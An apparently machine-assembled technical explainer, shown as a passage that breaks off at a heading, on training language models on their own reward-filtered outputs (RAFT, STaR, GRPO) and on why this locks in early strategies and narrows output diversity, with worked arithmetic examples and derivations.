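# Training language models on their own rewarded outputs: how early successes get locked in and diversity is lost

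## What does it mean to train a model on its own rewarded outputs?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment (a token) and so, token by token, to every possible continuation. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of human writing. A later stage, post-training, shifts its probabilities toward text that people want from it, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. In one common form of post-training, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and the developers train the model to reproduce the ones that passed, so nobody has to write out solutions for it. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

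Training a model on its own rewarded outputs means training it to reproduce the outputs that earned a high reward. This is a simple case of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical score (the reward) for what it did. One name for it is *reward-filtered self-imitation*. Papers use other names, including rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the training of two well-known reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, included a stage of it.

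### One round on one prompt

Take the prompt "What is 48 × 25?" A model with parameters $\theta$ defines a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$: the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with the complete output $a$. One complete output sampled from the policy is a *rollout*, and for a mathematics prompt it contains the working as well as the answer. Suppose that the rollouts for this prompt fall into four groups, with these invented probabilities:

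| Rollout | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting: 40 × 25 + 8 × 25 = 1,200 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Quartering: 12 × 100 = 1,200 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Rounding up: 50 × 25 − 2 × 25 = 1,200 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A slip that ends in a wrong number | 0.60 | 0 |

Four ways to answer are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real model has far more, and two of its rollouts that use the same method will differ in wording.

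The developers draw $n$ rollouts, say eight, and pass each one to a *verifier*, a program that assigns the reward. Here the verifier compares the final number with 1,200 and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This reward is *sparse*. It arrives only at the end of the rollout, so it doesn't show which steps were good, and on hard problems it is rarely 1. Flawed reasoning can also earn the reward, because two mistakes that cancel out give 1,200 as well. Koh and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o, review reasoning that had reached the right answer. When they steered training toward harder problems, flawed reasoning behind correct answers became more common, by 9 per cent on average.

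Suppose the eight rollouts are two splittings, one quartering and five slips. The loop discards the slips. The other three are the *accepted samples*, and the developers adjust $\theta$ to raise their log-likelihood, the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ over the three. If they fully maximized this log-likelihood on this prompt alone, the policy would produce splitting two thirds of the time and quartering one third. A real update stops far short of that because it takes small steps and has many other prompts to fit. The updated policy then produces the next eight rollouts.

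Accuracy on the prompt goes up, as intended. But the update contained no example of rounding up, which was as correct as the other two methods, only because it was not sampled. A method with a probability of 0.10 is missing from 43 per cent of all draws of eight.

Only three of the eight rollouts informed the update. That number, the *effective batch size*, can be far smaller than the number of rollouts sampled, and repetition reduces the useful data further. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions per question from a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. On average, 53 of the 100 were correct, but they contained only about five distinct lists of equations. A 33-billion-parameter model got 89 right and produced fewer than three distinct lists. (They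 counted 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as distinct, so the real variety was even lower.) Accepted samples are also spread unevenly across prompts. In a run on science questions, Koh and colleagues found that ten rounds of the loop trained on each hard question once or twice and on each easy one 10 to 13 times.

### Two ways to measure variety

*Entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

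Entropy is zero when only one output is possible and largest when all outputs are equally likely. If we use base-2 logarithms and count each row of the table as one output, the starting policy has an entropy of 1.57 bits, and the policy that fits the three accepted samples perfectly has 0.92 bits. A fall in entropy isn't harmful in itself, since removing wrong answers also lowers it. In this example, though, removing the wrong answers and keeping the three correct methods in their old proportions would only lower it to 1.50 bits. For real models, nobody can sum over all possible rollouts, so researchers usually compute the entropy of the next token and average it over positions.

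The other measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts for a prompt is correct. If a single rollout succeeds with probability $p$, and the rollouts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For the starting policy, pass@1 is 0.40 and pass@8 is 0.98. Researchers can estimate pass@$k$ from $n$ rollouts, $c$ of them correct, as $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ of the $n$ rollouts picked at random include at least one correct one. On a test set, they average this estimate over the problems. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) used $k = 96$ in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*.

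Pass@k is worth reporting alongside plain accuracy because the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might have a 0.40 chance of solving each of two problems before training, then always solve one and never solve the other afterward. Its pass@1 would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, while its pass@8 would drop from 0.98 to 0.50.

### The update rule, and why filtering is a policy gradient

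The plainest version of the loop is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning): sample several rollouts per prompt, keep the best, fine-tune on them, repeat. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write its fine-tuning step as the maximisation of

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{RAFT}}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ holds the accepted samples. It looks like ordinary supervised learning on a collection of good answers. Under some conditions it is also REINFORCE, a classical reinforcement-learning algorithm.

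REINFORCE climbs the expected reward directly. For one prompt that quantity is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\, r(x,a),$$

and with a 0/1 reward it is simply the success probability $p$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_a r(x,a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\, r(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

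REINFORCE estimates this from $n$ rollouts with the average $\hat g = \frac1n\sum_i r_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x)$. Now go back to RAFT. A rejected rollout has $r_i=0$, so a sum over the accepted samples is the same thing as a sum over all $n$ rollouts weighted by their rewards:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{RAFT}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid x)=n\,\hat g,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{RAFT}}(\theta)=n\,\nabla J(\theta).$$

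The factor $n$ only rescales the step size. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already noted in *STaR* that, in their version of the loop, multiplying by a 0/1 reward sets the gradient of every wrong rollout to zero, which has the same effect as filtering those rollouts out.

Three conditions sit inside this derivation. The reward has to be 0 or 1. The rollouts have to come from the very policy that the step updates (the step is then *on-policy*), and this stops being true after the first step on a batch; from then on RAFT climbs the likelihood of a fixed dataset that an older policy produced. And the loop has to add up the accepted samples. If it averages over the accepted samples of each prompt, the expected gradient becomes

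$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\,\nabla J(\theta),$$

which for each prompt still points the same way, but the scale now varies from prompt to prompt. With eight rollouts the factor is 7.7 for a prompt that the model solves one time in a hundred and 1.1 for a prompt that it solves nine times in ten. Averaging therefore gives hard prompts relatively more weight, when they yield a success at all.

What RAFT lacks is a *baseline*, a reference value $b$ that one subtracts from the reward so that each rollout counts with weight $r_i-b$ and below-average rollouts get pushed down. A baseline that does not depend on the rollout leaves the expected gradient alone, because

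$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The 0/1 filter and the same algorithm with a baseline make the same update on average, so any difference between their results must come from finite samples or from taking several steps on the same data. This matters for interpreting the results of Xiong and colleagues, whose REINFORCE uses rewards of +1 and −1, equivalent to doubling the 0/1 reward and subtracting a baseline of 1. Their REINFORCE therefore directly lowers the probability of failed outputs, while their RAFT does not.

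### What GRPO adds

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline from the other rollouts for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. GRPO drops the critic and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

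In the example, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each accepted sample gets a weight of +1.29 and each rejected one a weight of −0.77. Some accounts, such as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), use only the difference from the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. In both versions, rejected samples now have negative weights, so training makes the model less likely to produce them.

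The complete objective has two more parts, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out for the case of 0/1 rewards. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ of rollout $i$ under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. GRPO maximises the average over rollouts and tokens of

$$\min\big(s_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

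minus a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The ratio corrects for the age of the rollouts when a batch serves for several steps. The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further than a fraction $\epsilon$ in the rewarded direction. The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. Xiong and colleagues also added the ratio and the clipping to RAFT, under the name RAFT++, and found both versions of RAFT surprisingly close to GRPO in accuracy.

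A simple model of the policy shows what the group baseline does for an answer that nobody sampled. Give each of the four rows in the table an adjustable score $z_b$, and turn scores into probabilities with the softmax formula $\pi(b)=e^{z_b}/\sum_c e^{z_c}$. Then the gradient of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to $z_b$ is $1-\pi(b)$ if $b$ is the sampled row and $-\pi(b)$ if it is not. Under RAFT the three accepted samples each push the score of rounding up down by 0.10, for a total of −0.3. Under GRPO the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pushes on an unsampled row cancel exactly and its score stays put. (Rounding up may still gain probability in absolute terms after a RAFT step, because the score of the slips falls by more. It loses ground to the two correct methods that did come up.)

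The algorithms also differ when all eight rollouts are correct. Every advantage is then zero, so GRPO's only gradient from the prompt comes from the KL penalty. RAFT still raises the probability of whichever correct rollouts were sampled. When all eight are wrong, neither algorithm has a reward signal to use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others for the same prompt.

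### Where the loop comes from

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a neural network to play the board game Hex using a method they called expert iteration. A slow tree search (the expert) looked for strong moves, and the network (the apprentice) learned to imitate them. The improved network then guided the search to stronger moves. Havrilla and colleagues applied the name to language models, where the expert is just the model itself plus a filter. They sampled 96 solutions to each question, removed the wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned on the rest. This is a substantial change from the original method, because a filter can only keep what the model already produces, while a tree search can find moves that the network would hardly ever play.

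The name self-imitation comes from work on video games. In *Self-Imitation Learning*, Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018) kept an agent's past episodes in a replay buffer and trained it on the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,(R-V_\theta(s))_+$. Here $R$ is the return that followed action $a$ in state $s$, $V_\theta(s)$ is the agent's own estimate of the return, and the subscript plus sign sets negative values to zero, so the agent imitates only past actions that did better than expected. They hoped imitation would help exploration. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent that picks up a key by chance and learns to do so reliably can then discover the door. They also warned that imitation can hurt when a small reward is nearby and collecting it repeatedly leads to nothing further. The approach is still used for sparse rewards. In *Match or Replay*, Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026)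 store entire successful episodes and replay them, so one success can be used in many updates.

STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", brought this loop to language models. Zelikman and colleagues had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and retrained the model on it. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, accuracy began below 1 per cent on two-digit problems and reached 89.5 per cent overall after 16 rounds. A model trained on 10,000 examples without any working reached 76.3 per cent. The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new problems, because it learned nothing from its failures. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, let it reason backward, and then trained it on the result as if there had been no hint. STaR is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *EpiCaR*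 (2026), which describes it as a method that puts accuracy first and often worsens calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right).

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed *RAFT* as a more stable substitute for PPO in training on human preferences. They scored responses with a learned model of those preferences and kept the best of $K$ responses to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran a single round with a correctness check and called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

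These methods differ in a detail that is easy to overlook, namely which weights each round of training starts from.

| Method | What a round imitates | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex, Anthony and colleagues | Moves that the tree search recommends | A new network each round |
| Self-imitation learning, Oh and colleagues | Past actions that beat the agent's estimate | The current policy |
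| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | One solution per question if correct, or a hinted one | The original pretrained model |
| RAFT, Dong and colleagues | The best of $K$ responses | The current model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues | Correct, distinct solutions out of 100 | The pretrained model (one round only) |
| Expert iteration for language models, Havrilla and colleagues | Correct, distinct solutions out of 96 | The original pretrained model |

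GRPO, like RAFT, continues training from the current model. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original weights to avoid overfitting, and Havrilla and colleagues found restarting crucial for the best performance. Even with a restart, each new round trains on data from the latest model, so whatever earlier rounds favoured can return through the training set.

### Model collapse is a different problem

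The phrase *model collapse* usually refers to what happens when models train on model-written text that nobody has scored. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters write 80 documents, fine-tuned it on 40 of them picked at random, and repeated this for six generations. The text grew repetitive and its vocabulary shrank. The procedure used no reward, so it had no outside check on whether the writing was getting worse. In the filtered loop, the verifier checks every rollout, and accuracy normally goes up. Both procedures resample, so an output that fails to appear in one round has no example in that round's new data.

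The filtered loop has a narrower problem with a confusingly similar name, *mode collapse*, in which a policy concentrates on a few outputs or strategies although others are as good or better. Several processes can contribute to it. *Drift* is a change in the shares of equally rewarded options caused only by chance in sampling. *Lock-in* occurs when early sampling leads the policy to converge on one option, after which it practically never tries the others. *Confirmation bias* here means the feedback that can turn a small early difference into lock-in. Reinforced outputs come up more often and so get reinforced again, while the policy gets no evidence about alternatives it doesn't try. The term is borrowed from work on models that train on their own guessed labels.

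A model can lose a useful method even when every sample it trains on is correct. For 48 × 25, the verifier judged all eight rollouts correctly and accepted three, and training on those three raised the chance of a correct answer. Rounding up still lost probability to two methods that were no better, because of luck in the eight draws and because splitting was already more likely before training.

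## Does filtering by reward reduce diversity even with unlimited samples?

In the example of 48 × 25, rounding up became less likely partly because none of the eight samples happened to use it. With unlimited samples, every output would appear exactly as often as its probability implies, so any remaining narrowing would have to come from the update itself. An exact filter with a 0/1 reward removes the incorrect outputs and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions to one another. The policy still narrows when some correct strategies succeed more often than others, or when training takes ordinary gradient steps instead of fitting the filtered samples exactly.

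### The exact update

Suppose the loop draws unlimited rollouts, weights each one by its reward and fits the policy perfectly to the result. The new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)}{\sum_b \pi_t(b\mid x)\,r(x,b)}.$$

With a 0/1 reward, the denominator is the success probability $p$. The update divides the probability of every correct output by $p$ and sets the probability of every incorrect output to zero. For 48 × 25, where $p$ was 0.40, splitting goes from 0.20 to 0.50, and quartering and rounding up each go from 0.10 to 0.25. Splitting remains twice as likely as either of the others. A second round changes nothing, because every rollout now gets a reward of 1.

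Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the result the filtered model and shows that, of all policies that never fail, it is the closest to the starting policy $\pi_0$ in KL divergence. To see why, write $\pi_*$ for the filtered model and let $q$ be any policy that produces only correct outputs. Since $\pi_0 = p\,\pi_*$ on those outputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_*)+\log\frac1p .$$

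The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only if $q=\pi_*$.

Expected reward alone doesn't single out this policy, since the filtered model and a model that always answers by splitting both score 1. More generally, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that puts all its probability on correct outputs maximises the 0/1 objective, however it divides that probability among them. The objective therefore neither favours nor penalises collapse, and which of these policies training reaches depends on the updates made along the way.

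### Adding a KL penalty

With GRPO's KL penalty and the starting policy as the reference model, but without the clipping, the problem for one prompt is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,r(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

To find the best policy, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

$$r(a)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

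*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this solution as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. With a 0/1 reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct output by one factor and that of every failure by a smaller one, so the ratios among correct outputs again do not change. Failures keep some probability, and the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, the success rate on 48 × 25 rises from 0.40 to 0.83, and the probabilities of splitting, quartering and rounding up become 0.42, 0.21 and 0.21.

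Dymetman suggests choosing the desired success rate $\mu$ first and working back to $\beta$, which is otherwise hard to interpret. Here that means solving

$$\frac1\beta=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}-\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so a success rate of 99 per cent needs a $\beta$ of about 0.20. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model. Solving the problem a second time with the same reference model gives the same policy. If the developers reset the reference to the new policy, the odds of success rise by the same factor again, but the proportions among correct outputs still don't move.

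### Selection bias and reinforcement bias

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this optimum to explain why reinforcement learning loses diversity. In the paper's setting, the developers draw $N$ rollouts from the base model and the verifier marks the successes. The successes get an estimated reward of 1, and all other outputs get 0, including unsampled correct ones. The trained policy is the KL-regularised optimum for these estimated rewards. Gai and colleagues then prove two propositions.

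The first, *selection bias*, is that a correct output is more likely to gain probability if it was more likely to begin with. The proof rests on the chance of finding it at all, $1-(1-\pi_0(a))^N$, which increases with $\pi_0(a)$. The second, *reinforcement bias*, assumes that the estimated rewards are right for every correct output. The gain of each one is then proportional to its base probability:

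$$\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)\propto\pi_0(a).$$

Gai and colleagues conclude that the larger boosts to likely outputs further amplify the model's existing preferences, but their formula doesn't support this for diversity among correct outputs. If every correct output gains $c\,\pi_0(a)$ with the same $c$, its new probability is $(1+c)\,\pi_0(a)$, and the factor $1+c$ cancels from the ratio between any two of them. This check isn't in the paper, but a small example confirms it. If a prompt has two correct outputs, A at 0.4 and B at 0.1, and failures at 0.5, exact filtering raises A to 0.8 and B to 0.2. A gains four times as much as B, as the proposition requires, but A is four times as likely as B both before and after. Gai and colleagues' own measure of diversity, which compares the sum of the squared probabilities of correct outputs with the square of their total, is also unchanged.

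Selection bias narrows the policy when the number of samples is limited. With eight rollouts, the chance of finding A is 98 per cent and the chance of finding B is 57 per cent. If the draws include A and miss B, then with $\beta=1$ the ratio of A to B rises from 4 to 10.9. As $N$ grows, both chances approach 1 and the effect disappears, so neither proposition explains a loss of diversity under unlimited sampling.

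### When correct strategies differ in reliability

Filtering with a 0/1 check treats all passing outputs as equally good, but it favours strategies that pass more often. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often, and one succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. With unlimited samples, each round multiplies a strategy's relative share by its success rate, so after $t$ rounds the ratio of the first strategy's share to the second's is $(0.9/0.8)^t$. The split is about 76:24 after 10 rounds and 91:9 after 20, by which point the model rarely uses a strategy that still succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

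The calculation assumes that the success rates stay at 90 and 80 per cent, but they can change. If the failures are specific outputs that the policy can learn to avoid, the first round removes them. Both strategies then succeed every time, and their shares stay at 53:47. The rates stay fixed when the policy can learn which strategy to choose but can't predict which attempts will fail, for instance because each round brings new problems that look alike. Real training probably falls somewhere in between, since a model that practises a strategy also gets better at carrying it out.

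A KL penalty to a fixed reference stops the compounding, though it may allow a large one-off shift. The tilt multiplies the ratio of the two strategies by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 for $\beta=0.05$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.01$. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) examines the penalty with its arguments swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which grows without limit as the policy gives up something that the base model did. That might look like a safeguard. If the best strategy starts with share $\nu$ and beats all others by at least $\Delta$ in reward, however, the others together keep at most

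$$\frac{\beta\,(1-\nu)}{\Delta}.$$

For two strategies that start equal, with $\Delta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, that is 5 per cent. This is far more than the other penalty leaves, but the distribution is still strongly concentrated.

Differences in reliability can also arise from the network. The exact optimum is available only if the network can represent it, and Dymetman argues that real networks generally can't. Maximising the regularised objective then selects the representable policy $\pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the unreachable optimum. He illustrates the consequence with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy keeps the correct outputs in their base proportions but fails 7 per cent of the time. Another fails only 2 per cent of the time, but gives 88 per cent of its probability to a single correct output. The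 objective compares them by

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=(\mu'-\mu)-\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big],$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the success rates. With his numbers, the lopsided candidate wins once $\beta$ drops below about 0.064. The filtered model would beat both, but by assumption it isn't on offer. Dymetman argues that lowering $\beta$ in this situation pushes training toward ever fewer outputs, the reverse of what the exact theory predicts. How strong the effect is in a large model depends on how badly the network misses the filtered model, which his example can't settle.

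### Ordinary gradient steps

Real training takes a small step, samples again, and takes another. Return to outputs A and B, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 and failures at 0.5, and give each of the three options its own softmax score. Under the expected policy gradient, a step of size 1 changes the score of option $i$ by

$$\Delta z_i=\pi_i\,(r_i-p).$$

Here $p=0.5$, so A's score rises by 0.20, B's rises by 0.05, and the score of the failures falls by 0.25. The ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of $e^{0.15}$, from 4 to about 4.65. These changes are averages over all possible samples, so they don't depend on luck in sampling. A and B earn the same reward, but A is sampled four times as often, so its score rises four times as much. B's probability rises slightly, from 0.100 to 0.107, but its share of the correct outputs falls from 20 to under 18 per cent.

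The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the ordinary policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the scores. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) compares this with the *natural* policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. The natural gradient moves each score by $r_i-p$, without the factor $\pi_i$, so A and B get equal pushes and their ratio stays at 4. A natural gradient step of size $\eta$ lands exactly on the KL-regularised optimum around the current policy with $\beta=1/\eta$. The table compares the updates from the same starting point.

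| Update | A | B | Failures | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Exact filtering | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Natural gradient step of size 1, or KL optimum with β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 4.00 |
| Ordinary gradient step of size 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 4.65 |

RAFT can behave in either way. If it keeps taking small steps on one unlimited set of accepted samples, the ratio first rises above 4 and then returns to 4, because the best fit to those samples is 80:20. If it draws new samples after every small step, those samples reflect A's larger share, so training doesn't bring the ratio back down.

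Lochab and colleagues give the corresponding result for GRPO. For two correct outputs (or clusters of outputs that share a strategy), the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio per step is

$$\eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $K$ the number of rollouts and $A^{+}$ the advantage that every correct rollout receives. The drift favours whichever output is already ahead, and grows as the gap widens. They tested this on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, where the output that started as the most likely of the three ended up dominating them.

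The formula leaves implicit that $A^{+}$ shrinks as failures become rare, which slows the process a great deal. If we follow the expected gradient in very small steps from the starting point above, the ratio of A to B is about 10 when failures are down to 10 per cent, about 30 at 1 per cent, and about 90 at 0.1 per cent. Each further tenfold cut in failures also takes several times as much training as the one before. (With only one prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed but not this path.) The ratio eventually grows without limit. If a developer stops at 90 per cent accuracy, however, it has gone from 4:1 to 10:1, which is a real loss of variety but still far from leaving only one answer.

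### Does the objective itself cause the collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. They argue that collapse is a structural consequence of maximising expected reward, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. In their model, the reward comes only at the end and depends only on the final outcome. The policy is a softmax with one score per outcome, and training follows the exact gradient continuously. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its average reward minus the policy's average reward. Their theorem is

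$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j .$$

The next step in the argument is a feedback loop. Some outcome will have a slightly larger product $p_i a_i$ than the rest, if only because the initial weights are random. Its probability grows relative to the others, which increases the product and speeds up the growth. Equal rewards don't prevent this, because the more probable outcome still has the larger product.

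The theorem is correct under its assumptions, and for equal 0/1 rewards it reproduces the drift from 4 to 4.65. But it depends on using the ordinary gradient in softmax scores as much as on the objective. Under the natural gradient, the same objective gives $\frac{d}{dt}\log(p_i/p_j)=r_i-r_j$, which is zero for equally rewarded outcomes. The paper's abstract describes the drift as linear in the reward difference, which fits the natural gradient but not the theorem Sinha and colleagues prove. They also state that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, but a penalty adds its own term to the gradient. With a 0/1 reward, the KL-regularised optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among correct outcomes.

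When strategies earn unequal rewards, training with exact gradients can at first favor a worse strategy that starts out more common. Suppose one strategy has an average reward of 0.9 and a starting probability of 0.2, a second has 0.8 and 0.6, and the remaining 0.2 goes to failures. The policy's average reward is 0.66. Multiplying each strategy's probability by its advantage, meaning its reward minus that average, gives 0.048 for the better strategy and 0.084 for the worse one. The worse strategy therefore pulls further ahead, whereas exact filtering would have moved toward the better one at once. This lead can last a long time, but it can still reverse. Sinha and colleagues' own equation allows the reversal, although they conclude that the initial products determine the winner. Once failures have nearly vanished, the average reward rises above 0.8, the worse strategy's advantage turns negative,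 and the better strategy starts to catch up.

Their small grid experiment shows how a starting imbalance can arise even when rewards are equal. An agent could reach outcome A by 35 paths and outcome B by 7, so a policy that chose every path with equal probability would start by reaching A five times as often as B. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both outcomes early in training, but by the end nearly 100 per cent of its samples reached A. This is evidence against a failure to explore as the cause. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the objective, because training used finite groups of samples, which introduce chance effects that the theorem excludes. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome, a remedy that a later section compares with others.

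### Why common reasoning paths win

A language model produces an answer step by step, and different answers share their early steps, so the model doesn't have a separate adjustable score for each complete answer. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version of this process. It treats each reasoning step as a state in a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. A chain of thought is a path from a question through several layers of states to an answer. The paper calls a path *easy-to-reason* if the base model finds every step on it likely, and *hard-to-reason* if at least one step is unlikely.

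One paper calls a method *valid* for a task if it solves some of the task's problems, and *correct* for a problem if it solves that problem. For example, comparing the digits from left to right shows that 3.9 is greater than 3.11, and so does calculating the difference. For 0.8 + 3.1 > 2.11 + 1.0, only calculation works. Both methods are therefore valid for the task, but only calculation is correct for the second problem.

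Bu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty and with exact expected gradients, REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO eventually push the probability of every valid hard-to-reason path below any chosen threshold. The tuned model then almost always fails on problems that only those paths can solve. In the proof, where an easy and a hard path diverge, the next step on the easy path has the larger advantage. Each update therefore lowers the odds of the hard step relative to the easy one, and these reductions accumulate.

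The larger advantage comes from Bu and colleagues' assumption that a valid path's chance of being correct on a random problem is proportional to how likely the base model is to take it. They base this on the common practice of measuring a problem's difficulty by how often a model solves it. Under this assumption, common paths are also more reliable, so the theorem combines the effects of unequal reliability and the softmax gradient. It doesn't cover a rare method that works as often as the common one.

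The simulation ran 1,000 training steps on a chain of four layers with two states each. The easy path was correct for 73 per cent of problems, two hard paths for 13 per cent each, and a third hard path for under 1 per cent. Training changed the mix of generated paths as follows.

| Training | Valid easy paths (%) | Valid hard paths (%) | Invalid paths (%) | Easy paths per hard path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
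| None (base model) | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 | 2.7 |
| REINFORCE | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 27 |
| RAFT | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 41 |
| PPO | 91.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 17 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 2.9 |

Without the penalty, the hard paths became rarer, both in absolute terms and relative to the easy one. With the penalty, the hard paths doubled in frequency and the ratio of easy to hard paths barely changed, but there were many more invalid paths. A mild exponential tilt would have roughly the same effect as the penalty did here.

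RAFT comes out as the most selective method, but this result needs some caution. Bu and colleagues include an extra factor of $1+\log\pi$ in its gradient, which they say widens the gap between easy and hard paths. The factor appears because they also differentiate through the model's sampling probabilities. The usual RAFT step treats the accepted samples as fixed data, so it doesn't have this factor. The factor would also be negative for any step with a probability below about 0.37, so training would discourage rare steps that had led to correct answers.

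Bu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. The assumption that matters most here is that common paths are the reliable ones, and it can fail because the habitual shortcut is usually wrong on some kinds of problem. On those problems, exact filtering would shift probability toward the rarer method from the first round. Ordinary gradient steps might keep favouring the shortcut for a while, because the model samples it much more often.

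## How can a few lucky successes decide what the model learns?

An exact filter keeps correct strategies in their old proportions, but it needs unlimited rollouts. With a limited number, confirmation bias can lock the model into a strategy that had a few lucky early successes, even when an alternative is as good or better. Psychologists and engineers worked out the mathematics of this feedback decades before language models, using the *bandit problem*. In this problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms and sees only that arm's reward.

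### The linear reward-inaction rule

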